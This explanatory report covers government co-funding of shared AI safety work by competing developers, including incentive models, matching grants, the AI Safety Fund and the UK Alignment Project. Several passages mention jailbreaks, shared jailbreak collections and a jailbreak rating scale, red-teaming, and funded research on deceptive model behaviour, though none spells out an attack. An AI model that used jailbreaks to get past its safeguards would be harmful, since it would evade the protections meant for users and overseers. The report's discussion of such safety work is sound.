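# Publicly co-funded safety collaboration between competing AI developers

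## What is pre-competitive safety work, and what does public co-funding mean?

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, both back it. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) puts the fund's total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

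Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers compete on capability and price, but they share many safety problems, such as finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Governments have begun to pay part of the cost of joint work on these problems and to ask the companies for the rest. What the public gets for its money depends on which work the companies are willing to share and what they actually contribute.

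### Where the line falls

Pre-competitive work is work whose results rivals are willing to share because it does not determine which of them wins customers. Chip makers and drug companies used the term long before AI developers did. People at the companies have to judge whether a piece of work qualifies, and they can disagree, because no property of the work settles the question.

A method for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is fairly clearly pre-competitive. Few customers choose a model for the quality of its pathogen tests, and every frontier developer needs such tests. Rivals discuss them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the members' experts sorted information from a test by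 who should receive it. They recommended that developers generally publish the research question, the broad method and the limits of the study, but share a fully specified account of how an attack might unfold only with trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers. A specific weakness in a specific model should go only to those who need to act on it.

Most of the Forum's reasons for secrecy concern misuse, but a few are commercial. The experts say that custom-built tests may be too proprietary to publish, and they also cite proprietary concerns when they recommend keeping training data private. Even in about the easiest case for sharing, then, a company withholds some material because it is commercially valuable.

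The disputed cases are safety techniques that also make a model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

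Bucknall and colleagues separate two worries about sharing this kind of work: that it might advance what AI systems in general can do, and that it might help a rival catch up with the leader. They are writing about rival states, but the second worry applies fairly directly to companies. A company that shares a better technique gives up some of its lead, and a company that is behind has a strong incentive to call the technique safety research.

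Even a method for testing models can be used to improve them. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance. One of these was to tell the model to "think step by step". Bucknall and colleagues point out that this instruction improved results on many tasks, and that developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some models.

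An agreement between two developers to hold back their next models for three months is not pre-competitive, because it affects when customers can buy them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that US courts may treat such an agreement as an unlawful restriction of output. Yet the delay might do more for safety than any shared test, because it would give the developers time to investigate a danger and fix it. A programme limited to pre-competitive work therefore leaves some of the most important safety decisions to each company alone.

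The subject of a piece of work often doesn't settle whether it is pre-competitive, so members of the Frontier Model Forum also draw the line by purpose. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement of March 2025 under which members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for listed purposes connected with safety and security. The rule is workable in principle but harder to enforce than one based on subject matter, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's model fails cannot easily forget it when working on their own company's product.

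### Evaluation, and two kinds of training

A safety evaluation tests a model's capabilities or behaviour to help assess the harm it could cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* contrasts such tests with commercial evaluations, which typically measure performance. A capability test might check whether a model knows how to grow a dangerous virus, while a behaviour test might check whether it explains the procedure to a stranger who asks. A model can have this knowledge and still refuse to share it.

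Testers use several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so anyone can rerun it on another model and compare the results. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. A controlled trial measures how a model affects the people who use it. In the Forum's example, testers give one group a frontier model and limit another to web search, then ask both to complete steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates the "uplift", the extra danger the model adds to what people could already do.

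The stage at which testers need access to the model also depends on what they want to learn. They test the finished version to see whether its safeguards work. To learn the most the model could do if misused, they test it before the developer adds safeguards, and they may train it further or connect it to other software. A benchmark is easy to share once someone has written it, but outsiders can test a model without its safeguards only if the developer gives them access.

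Funding for "safety training" could mean two things in this field. One is teaching people to do safety work, such as designing an evaluation or running a red-team exercise. AISI's scientists do some of this when they mentor researchers the Alignment Project funds.

The other sense is the training of the model itself, meaning the methods and data a developer uses to teach it to behave safely. The Forum's agreement allows a member that hears of a weakness to generate artificial examples of it and use them to fine-tune its own model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case so that it learns to handle the problem.

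Training and data each make it hard to get rivals to share the cost, but for different reasons. A person who has learned a skill can take it to a competitor. Every company that receives a copy of a dataset can use it in full, and some of the data that make a model safer may also make it more pleasant to use, so the dispute over human feedback applies here too.

### Who puts in what

Public co-funding means that a government pays part of a programme's cost and the participants pay the rest, whatever kind of research the programme involves. Public money alone does not make a programme co-funded. In September 2026 LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems, secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. No competing developer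 contributed to that sum. LawZero also holds a grant for work on the same system from the Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies can contribute their share in four ways. Cash is the simplest, because the organisers can spend it on whatever the programme lacks. The other three are in-kind contributions, in which a company gives something useful to the programme instead of money.

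Computing credits let researchers use a company's machines without paying, and model credits let them send requests to its models. The Alignment Project can offer both kinds to the people it funds. Academics seldom have the computers needed for experiments on large models, so credits may be worth more to them than a modest grant. Credits are hard to value, however, because £1 million of them may cost the company much less than that to provide, especially if its machines would otherwise be idle, and researchers can spend them only with that company.

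Access to models is even harder to price. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They may have excluded unreleased models because, as a Lawfare article suggests, they feared that testing them would draw the attention of competition regulators. A developer gives up little by granting access to a public model. Early access, or access to a version without safeguards, reveals things the developer would much rather keep from a rival, though it may be more willing to show them to a government tester.

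The last way to contribute is to give staff time and information. A company short of experienced researchers gives up something valuable when one of them spends a month helping to design a shared test. A warning about a newly found "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, takes almost no effort to pass on and can spare five other companies the same trouble. An accountant would record the researcher's month as a contribution but might well miss the warning.

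Governments, for their part, have four main ways of adding public money:

- A grant pays for a stated piece of work. The Alignment Project's grants in 2025 ran from £50,000 to £1 million.
- A matching grant releases public money in a fixed ratio to what participants put in. At one to one, £5 million from developers brings £5 million from the government, and nothing from developers brings nothing.
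- A shared facility is something that the government builds or buys and many people use. Bucknall and colleagues note that some states are investing in public computing for academic research, including research on AI safety. They add that the same machines could serve harmful ends if nobody sets safeguards on their use.
- A prize goes to whoever reaches a stated goal. Those who try and fail bear their own costs, so prizes suit problems with a clear finishing line, and a good deal of alignment research has none.

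Forms of public co-funding can overlap. The Alignment Project, for example, gives out grants from a pooled fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) describes pledges to that fund and mentions no ratio between public and private shares, so the project is co-funded without being a matching scheme.

### Free-riders, defectors and the role of the organiser

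Suppose five developers pay for a set of biological tests and publish it, and a sixth, which paid nothing, runs the tests on its own model. The sixth is free-riding, which means benefiting from shared work while paying little or nothing towards it. It has broken no promise, and its conduct even helps safety, since one more model has been tested. The harm comes later, because the five may be less willing to pay for the next set.

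Defection means breaking or abandoning a commitment made to a programme or its members. A developer would defect if it pledged computing credits and then withheld them, or if it learned of a weakness through the Forum's agreement and used that knowledge to win customers from the company that reported it. (These cases are invented, like the sixth developer.) Game theorists use the word more broadly. Amanda Askell and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, describe a race to the bottom on safety as a situation in which all would gain from cooperating but each believes it is in its interest "to defect". In that usage, a company can defect without having promised anything. The narrower sense is more useful for designing a programme because it separates defection from free-riding, which needs a different remedy. Organisers can discourage free-riding by sharing results only with paying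 members, though this leaves other models untested. To discourage defection, they need a way to detect breaches and a penalty that members have accepted beforehand.

Programmes also differ in what their organisers do themselves. In direct delivery, the programme's own staff do the testing, research or teaching. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works this way when its researchers measure how well models carry out cyber attacks. In facilitation, the programme sets standards, brings people together, accredits or part-funds, while others do the work. AISI does this through the Alignment Project, whose first 60 projects belong to outside researchers. The two roles are not sharply separate, because AISI's scientists advise those researchers during their projects, and a body can take on both roles.

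### What a pledge leaves open

Additionality is the part of the spending or work that would not have happened without the programme. If a developer gives a public fund £5 million that it had planned to give to university researchers, the fund grows but total spending on safety does not. If the developer had planned to give the researchers only £2 million, the additional part would be £3 million. The pledge is the same in both cases, and outsiders rarely know what the company would otherwise have spent.

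OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the company's $7.5 million grant, states plainly that the money allowed the Alignment Project to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new programme or influencing the selection. This is a reasonable case that the grant added projects within the fund. It doesn't show what OpenAI would otherwise have spent on outside research, or whether the extra projects would have found another sponsor.

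Researchers could partly check whether other sponsors would have funded the work. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so they could find out what happened to the other 41. If most of those went ahead anyway, the grants changed less than their total suggests. The comparison would be rough, since reviewers presumably turned down the weaker proposals, and it would not cover the companies' own budgets.

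Plans can also change after they are announced. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round of the Alignment Project to open that summer. By August the project had awarded the first £27 million, but it had closed to applications and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". Claims about what was pledged, what was awarded and what effect the funding had therefore need separate evidence.

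Any programme of this kind raises three questions. Does public co-funding get competing developers to pay for safety evaluation and training that none of them can keep to itself? How do such programmes deal with members that free-ride or defect? How does a programme move from doing the work itself to helping others do it?

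## Why would a competitor pay, and what does public money change?

Suppose four developers can each give money to a shared set of safety tests, and every pound given is worth 40p to each of them. The benefit might come from a lower chance of an accident that hurts the whole industry, or from not having to write the same test in-house. Together the four gain £1.60 from each pound, but the developer that pays gets back only 40p and loses 60p. The loss is the same whatever the other three do, so nobody pays.

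Economists call the tests a public good because one developer's use of them doesn't prevent another's, and it is hard to exclude developers that don't pay.

If the government adds *m* pounds for every pound a developer gives, the developer's pound buys 1 + *m* pounds of testing, which is worth 0.40 × (1 + *m*) to it. The developer breaks even when *m* is 1.5, so a match alone is enough only if the government adds at least £1.50 per private pound. At the more familiar one-to-one match, the developer gets back 80p for each pound it gives and loses 20p.

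The programme can close that gap by offering only its members a benefit worth more than 20p for each pound they give. The benefit might be early access to the results, or a vote on which dangers the testers look at first. The vote is probably better, because the programme can still publish the tests.

The 40p is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody knows the true figure. If a pound of testing is worth 50p to each developer, a one-to-one public match is just enough. If it is worth 25p, the government has to put in £3 for every private pound. Developers know more about the value than officials do, and each has a reason to understate it.

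### A project that needs everyone

The testing fund can grow a pound at a time, but some projects are useless until they are fully funded. For example, a testing facility might cost £16 million and be worth £5 million to each of four developers. If all four pay £4 million, each gains £1 million. If one refuses, the other three would have to pay £5.33 million each, which is more than the facility is worth to them, so they would drop it. The project needs all four developers, so none can hope to get the facility free.

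Then the government gives the project £4 million with no conditions, which creates an opportunity to free-ride that did not exist before. Three developers can now cover the remaining £12 million at £4 million each and still gain overall. A developer that credibly refuses to join gets £5 million of benefit without paying, compared with a gain of £2 million if all four split the £12 million equally. All four would like to be the one that refuses, but if two of them do, the project fails.

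If the government pays the same £4 million only when all four developers pay, each developer's share falls to £3 million, and the project also loses the grant if any developer refuses.

| Public money | Each share if all four pay | Each share if one refuses | Do the other three go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4m | £5.33m | No |
| £4m, unconditional | £3m | £4m | Yes |
| £4m, only if all four pay | £3m | £5.33m | No |

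The condition gives every developer a veto, which a company could use to extract better terms or to stop a project it dislikes. It also works only if the developers believe the government would let a useful facility fail, and a minister who has publicly announced the facility may find that hard to do.

The worst result, in which no developer pays, remains possible under all three arrangements. If a developer expects the others to pay nothing, its own pledge achieves nothing, so it keeps its money. This result is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its own decision alone.

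### Refunds and guarantees

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes two reasons for not paying, using the example of a town that needs a dike. A resident may stay at home because he expects the neighbours to build it anyway, which is free-riding, or because he expects too few neighbours to come and his work to be wasted. Even people who would never free-ride can fail to build the dike for the second reason.

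Refunds address the fear that a contribution will be wasted. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a group that wants a streetlight. Everyone gives what they like, and the collector builds the light if the gifts cover the cost and refunds everyone if they don't. Whenever the light is worth more to the group than it costs, there is an equilibrium in which the group pays for it. There are also many equilibria in which the gifts fall short, but Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible people would not get stuck in them.

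Their argument is easiest to follow with an example in which a light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Nobody sensible gives more than 0.6, so each person knows the other will leave at least 0.4 to cover, and giving less than that is pointless. Once both give more than 0.4, either person can cover any shortfall while giving less than 0.6 in total, and gains by doing so.

This reasoning requires each person to know what the light is worth to the other. Bagnoli and Lipman call that a very strong assumption, though they show that small amounts of uncertainty do little harm when there is only one light. Rival developers are much further from knowing each other's valuations, because a company that disclosed what it would pay for a biological test would also reveal something about how worried it is by its own model.

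The method also breaks down when the collector can build more or less depending on how much money is raised. Suppose two people each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and the first light costs 1 and the second 1.3. Both lights are worth building, but to fund them at least one person must give 1 or more. If that person gives 1 less, there is still enough money for the first light, so they save 1 and lose only the 0.7 they would have gained from the second. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting for one light at a time and stopping at the first shortfall. A testing programme would therefore raise the money for one stage before opening the next, so that a company that holds back money puts a whole stage at risk.

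Tabarrok goes further and removes the equilibrium in which nobody pays. If the project fails for lack of signatures, the organiser promises a small payment to everyone who did sign. For the £16 million facility, the government might offer £100,000 to each signatory if any developer refuses. A developer then gains £100,000 by signing if another refuses, and at least £1 million if the other three sign. Signing is the better choice either way, and if all four see this, the government never has to pay.

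The guarantee costs little in theory, but it too depends on knowing what the project is worth to each participant. In Tabarrok's model, the guarantee no longer ensures success when these values vary and are private. In one case, where any value between zero and one is equally likely and an organiser sets the terms to maximise profit, the contract succeeds only about half the time. A government doesn't need to make a profit and could set easier terms, but it would still have to guess the values.

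### When public money replaces private money

In the testing example, nobody was paying, so public money could not displace private spending. But if developers already fund some safety work, a public grant may lead them to cut their own spending, which economists call crowding out.

In 1986, Theodore Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian worked out a well-known version of the theory, which predicts that public money will crowd out private giving one for one. Suppose the government taxes a donor £1 and gives it to a fund the donor already supports. The donor can offset the tax by giving £1 less. If every donor does this, the fund's total stays the same.

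Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this on 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The payoffs made contributing three tokens each the equilibrium, while six each was best for the group. Other students played the same game with a "tax" that automatically put two of each student's tokens into the fund. If the theory held exactly, the fund would end up with the same total in both versions.

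Students who were taxed two tokens cut their voluntary giving by only about 1.4 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5%. Andreoni reshuffled the groups every four rounds, and in the last round before each reshuffle the figure rose to 84%. He concludes that people get some private satisfaction from giving. In the studies of real charities that he reviews, crowding out was far lower, between 5% and 28%.

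These percentages are not a reliable guide to how AI developers would behave. A company has no warm feelings about giving, although good publicity may have a similar effect. The experiment also taxed the givers themselves, whereas frontier developers pay only a small share of the taxes that fund a public grant. For them the grant is close to a gift, and they could spend the money it saves them on anything.

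A developer has less reason to cut its own contribution under a matching grant than under a lump sum, because each £1 it withholds also loses the public money that would have matched it. But developers can still claim the match for work they had already planned, so the grant may not lead to additional work.

### Joint research between firms that compete

So far the four developers share only a cost. Real developers also sell competing products, and research that helps a rival can lose them customers. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models this with two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce.

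Research lowers a firm's own production cost, and a fraction β of the saving leaks to the rival free of charge. This leak is the spillover. If firm 1 does research *x*₁ and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit is *A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂. Solving the production stage gives firm 1's output:

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

Here *a* is the highest price any customer would pay and *b* is the rate at which the price falls as output grows. The term (2β − 1)*x*₂ is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. It is positive when β is above one half, so firm 1 gains more from the leaked saving than it loses by facing a cheaper competitor, and negative when β is below one half.

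Firms that set their research budgets separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that set them jointly take it into account, so they do more research when spillovers are high and less when spillovers are low. With γ for how steeply research costs rise, the two levels are:

- Separately: (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Jointly: (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

For example, suppose *a* − *A* and *b* are 1 and γ is 2. At β = 0.8, cooperation raises each firm's research from 0.18 to 0.31 units. At β = 0.2, it cuts research from 0.26 to 0.16 units.

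Two years later, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added in an erratum under the same title that pre-competitive research probably has higher spillovers than product development, because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. By that reasoning, joint decisions should increase spending on something like pathogen tests. The effect is less certain for a training technique that also makes a model more pleasant to use, since a developer could capture much of the benefit by keeping the technique secret.

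The effect of collaboration depends on whether the firms set budgets together or only share results. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) find that when firms pool results but set their own budgets, technology improves less than if they had worked separately, and prices rise, because each firm can wait for the others' results. When firms also coordinate their budgets, consumers and producers together usually do best. A collaboration that shares findings without agreeing on who will produce them could therefore yield fewer findings than the firms would have produced separately.

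However, lower spending is not always a loss. *High Tech R&D Subsidies* reports that members of SEMATECH, the American chip consortium, cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, and attributes the cut to less duplication. If four developers have each been writing the same test, one good version costs less. But some duplication of safety tests is worth keeping, because a second team may catch what the first missed.

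### Models of AI safety

In those models, the worst outcome is lost profit. Models of AI competition add the possibility of a disaster, which raises a new concern that developers may use the benefit of a safety subsidy to advance capability.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues built a safety-performance trade-off model around this worry. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it with a hypothetical breakthrough that makes safety cheaper for everyone, so AI systems are safer at any given level of performance. But a developer can also use the breakthrough to build a more capable and riskier system than it would have dared to build before. Competition encourages this, and the extra risk can cancel the whole safety benefit. Drivers who go faster because they wear a seat belt similarly lose some of its protection, though usually not all of it.

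Cheaper safety reduces risk when developers are already building the most capable models they can, because they have no room to turn extra safety into performance. This means, oddly, that safety research helps most when companies care little about safety. Moderately careful companies have held back some performance, and a small improvement in safety may encourage them to use it. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk could even rise above its old level, but only under assumptions that rarely apply in practice.

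*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that some design choices may improve both safety and performance, and recommends measuring any trade-off between them under realistic conditions. Developers have their own reasons to pay for designs that improve both. Public money is better spent where improving safety reduces performance, which is also where the risk of compensation needs watching.

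The form of the subsidy also matters. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the effect of cheaper computing power that developers can use for either safety or performance. In their model, safety grows with the computing power used for it (at a rate α) and gets harder to achieve as performance rises (at a rate θ). Performance grows with its own computing power at a rate β, which is not a spillover rate here. If developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β.

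Suppose α and β are both one half, so the dividing line is θ = 1. If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, the measure of safety is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. It rises by 19% at θ = 0.5 and falls by 29% at θ = 2. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues suggest θ would be low where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars.

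This is a fairly strong argument for restricting computing credits to named safety projects. Even then, a developer that had planned to pay for those projects itself can move its own machines to capability work. Subsidising a careful company does not reliably improve safety either. Jensen and colleagues find that it typically helps if the company is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often reduces safety if the company is only somewhat more worried.

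Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about safety research. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and "pace" when it is high, meaning the leader waits for the threshold to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

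In this model, the firms watch each other and can respond, whereas in the trade-off model they settle on a level of risk. Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth. Public funding of safety research would then make restraint easier as well as making models safer. It would not guarantee restraint, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

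*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much safety spending can do on its own. In its scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, without slowing the race, would lower that chance only to 53.6%. A binding common limit on computing for capability research would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%.

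These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example and describes them as judgements, not estimates. The comparison is still useful because the large gain comes from an agreement about speed, which is not pre-competitive work. On this model, a co-funded testing programme would be worth having but would leave most of the danger in place.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings at once, partly because none of them could get ahead. Kamien and colleagues similarly find that the motive to do one's own research weakens. That may be welcome in capability research, but in safety research it is the problem that public money is supposed to solve.

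### Few players, repeated dealings and rivalry

The testing example assumed four developers, a single decision, an equal interest in avoiding accidents and no ill will. Changing these assumptions greatly raises or lowers the required match.

It helps that the group has only four developers. If the same £1.60 of benefit were spread over sixteen, each would get 10p per pound, and the break-even match would be nine to one. Developers also tend to race harder when there are more of them, at least in Gan's model. But a published test benefits more companies than those taking part, and a programme cannot assume that the group will stay at four.

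Repeated dealings help more. Suppose each developer gives £1 million a year for as long as the others do, and all stop for good if any one stops. With no match, each nets £600,000 a year. A developer that stops gets £1.2 million in that year and nothing afterwards. A developer therefore has reason to continue if it values a pound next year at 50p or more today, allowing for the chance that the programme will have ended.

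With a one-to-one match, each developer nets £2.2 million a year by paying, and could get £2.4 million once by stopping. It now has reason to keep paying even if it values next year's pound at only about 8p. So a match too small to persuade a developer to pay in a single decision can make a continuing arrangement much more stable. This is probably the best argument for the modest ratios governments tend to offer.

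The arrangement works only if the developers can see who has paid, which is hard when contributions come as credits or staff time. They must also carry out the threat to stop the tests, even though stopping would hurt them all. Visibility also matters in the models of racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals do. Poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to give way.

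There is some evidence that people copy a rival's conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 people playing a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

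The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found no significant effects. Neither the maximum risk, whether 60% or 90%, nor the players' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they played unsafe. The players were also individuals whose setbacks hurt nobody else, so the experiment is at most weak evidence about companies that share a danger.

Whether developers share the danger depends on the accident. In the models of catastrophe, everyone loses everything, so each firm has a stake in its rivals' safety. After a smaller accident, the whole industry might face strict rules or public distrust, which gives rivals good reason to pay for each other's tests, but they have less reason to prevent an accident that would send them the affected company's customers.

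If rivalry is strong enough, a firm may refuse to contribute even when public money matches its contribution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which a firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. With four equally matched firms, avoiding disaster is worth 1 to a firm that doesn't mind who wins (*e* = 0), but only a quarter as much to a firm that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1).

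The same attitude lowers the payer's return in the testing example, where each pound gives the three rivals £1.20 of benefit between them. If the payer counts every pound of a rival's gain as a 20p loss to itself, its own return falls from 40p to 16p, and the break-even match rises from 1.5 to 5.25. If it counts the loss as about 33p, its return falls to zero and it will not pay at any matching ratio. The government would then have to fund the tests itself, offer a large enough private benefit, or legally require developers to contribute.

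## What have AI developers contributed to shared safety research?

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund to pay independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models. No government contributed, so the fund gives a rough idea of what frontier developers will pay for without public support, although philanthropists also gave money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the other donors as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

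The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund's total at $12 million and gives no breakdown by donor. Tax records show that OpenAI's non-profit arm gave the fund $1 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). If that was OpenAI's whole share and the other three companies each gave the same, the developers paid a third of the total and the philanthropists the rest. This is only a guess, because OpenAI may have given more in other years.

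The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the plan at launch for an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. The first round of grants began in April 2024 and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models.

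The second round went less smoothly. Meridian called for proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100, but in June 2025 it announced that it was closing down. The Forum took over the fund and awarded $5.2 million that November. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, including university groups and specialist testing organisations such as Apollo Research and SecureBio. Less than $3 million of the $12 million can remain, even before running costs, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that tackle urgent obstacles to safety research.

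The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, test whether a model can help someone fix practical problems in virus research. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can use it whether or not they helped fund it. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, the Forum was still reviewing whether releasing them would help an attacker.

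### Contributions of information

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share safety information under an agreement they made in March 2025. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security weaknesses. It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

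The update doesn't say how many warnings were shared, break them down by company or describe any fix that resulted from one. The Forum has good reason to keep the details secret, since they could help attackers. It could publish the number of warnings from each member at much less risk, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply nearly all the warnings. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with frontier developers that are not members.

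This work later produced a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyber attacks. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that companies might otherwise rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors using the scale reach similar ratings, and it invited comments until 21 December 2026.

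The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. This work costs the Forum's members little in cash. Their fees fund the Forum, which had $3 million in operating revenue in its 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 for each of six members. The larger contribution is probably the time of the companies' experts, which the Forum's revenue does not include.

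### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropists, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic would provide computing resources. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several philanthropic funders joined, adding another £12 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total.

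The official announcements give a figure for only one funder, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. AISI and the government have described the funders as public, corporate and philanthropic but have not said how much of the £27 million came from each group, and it is unclear whether the total includes the value of computing credits. The public share could be most of the remaining £21.4 million or much less. This is a serious gap in a co-funded programme, because nobody outside it can calculate the ratio of private to public money.

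AISI runs the selection. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned adviser, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. About one in 13 applicants won a grant, and the average grant was around £450,000.

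In one project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what the systems should remember and deliberately forget. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce and to steer training towards a safer one.

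The Stanford project also shows how hard it is to keep safety research separate from capability research. According to the AI Security Institute, the researchers will test whether a change to part of the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Any developer would want that result, whether or not it cares about safety. If the method works and the researchers publish it, the Alignment Project will have paid for an improvement that every competitor can use, and the effect on safety will depend on how they use it.

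The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The second round was due to open that summer but did not, although AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for other academic grants.

By then, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. Nobody has publicly linked their departure to the missing round, but the programme depended so heavily on a few specialists that another round would probably be hard to run without them.

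### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced a much larger programme. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints, sets £100 million of public money beside up to £200 million from two competing developers:

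- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

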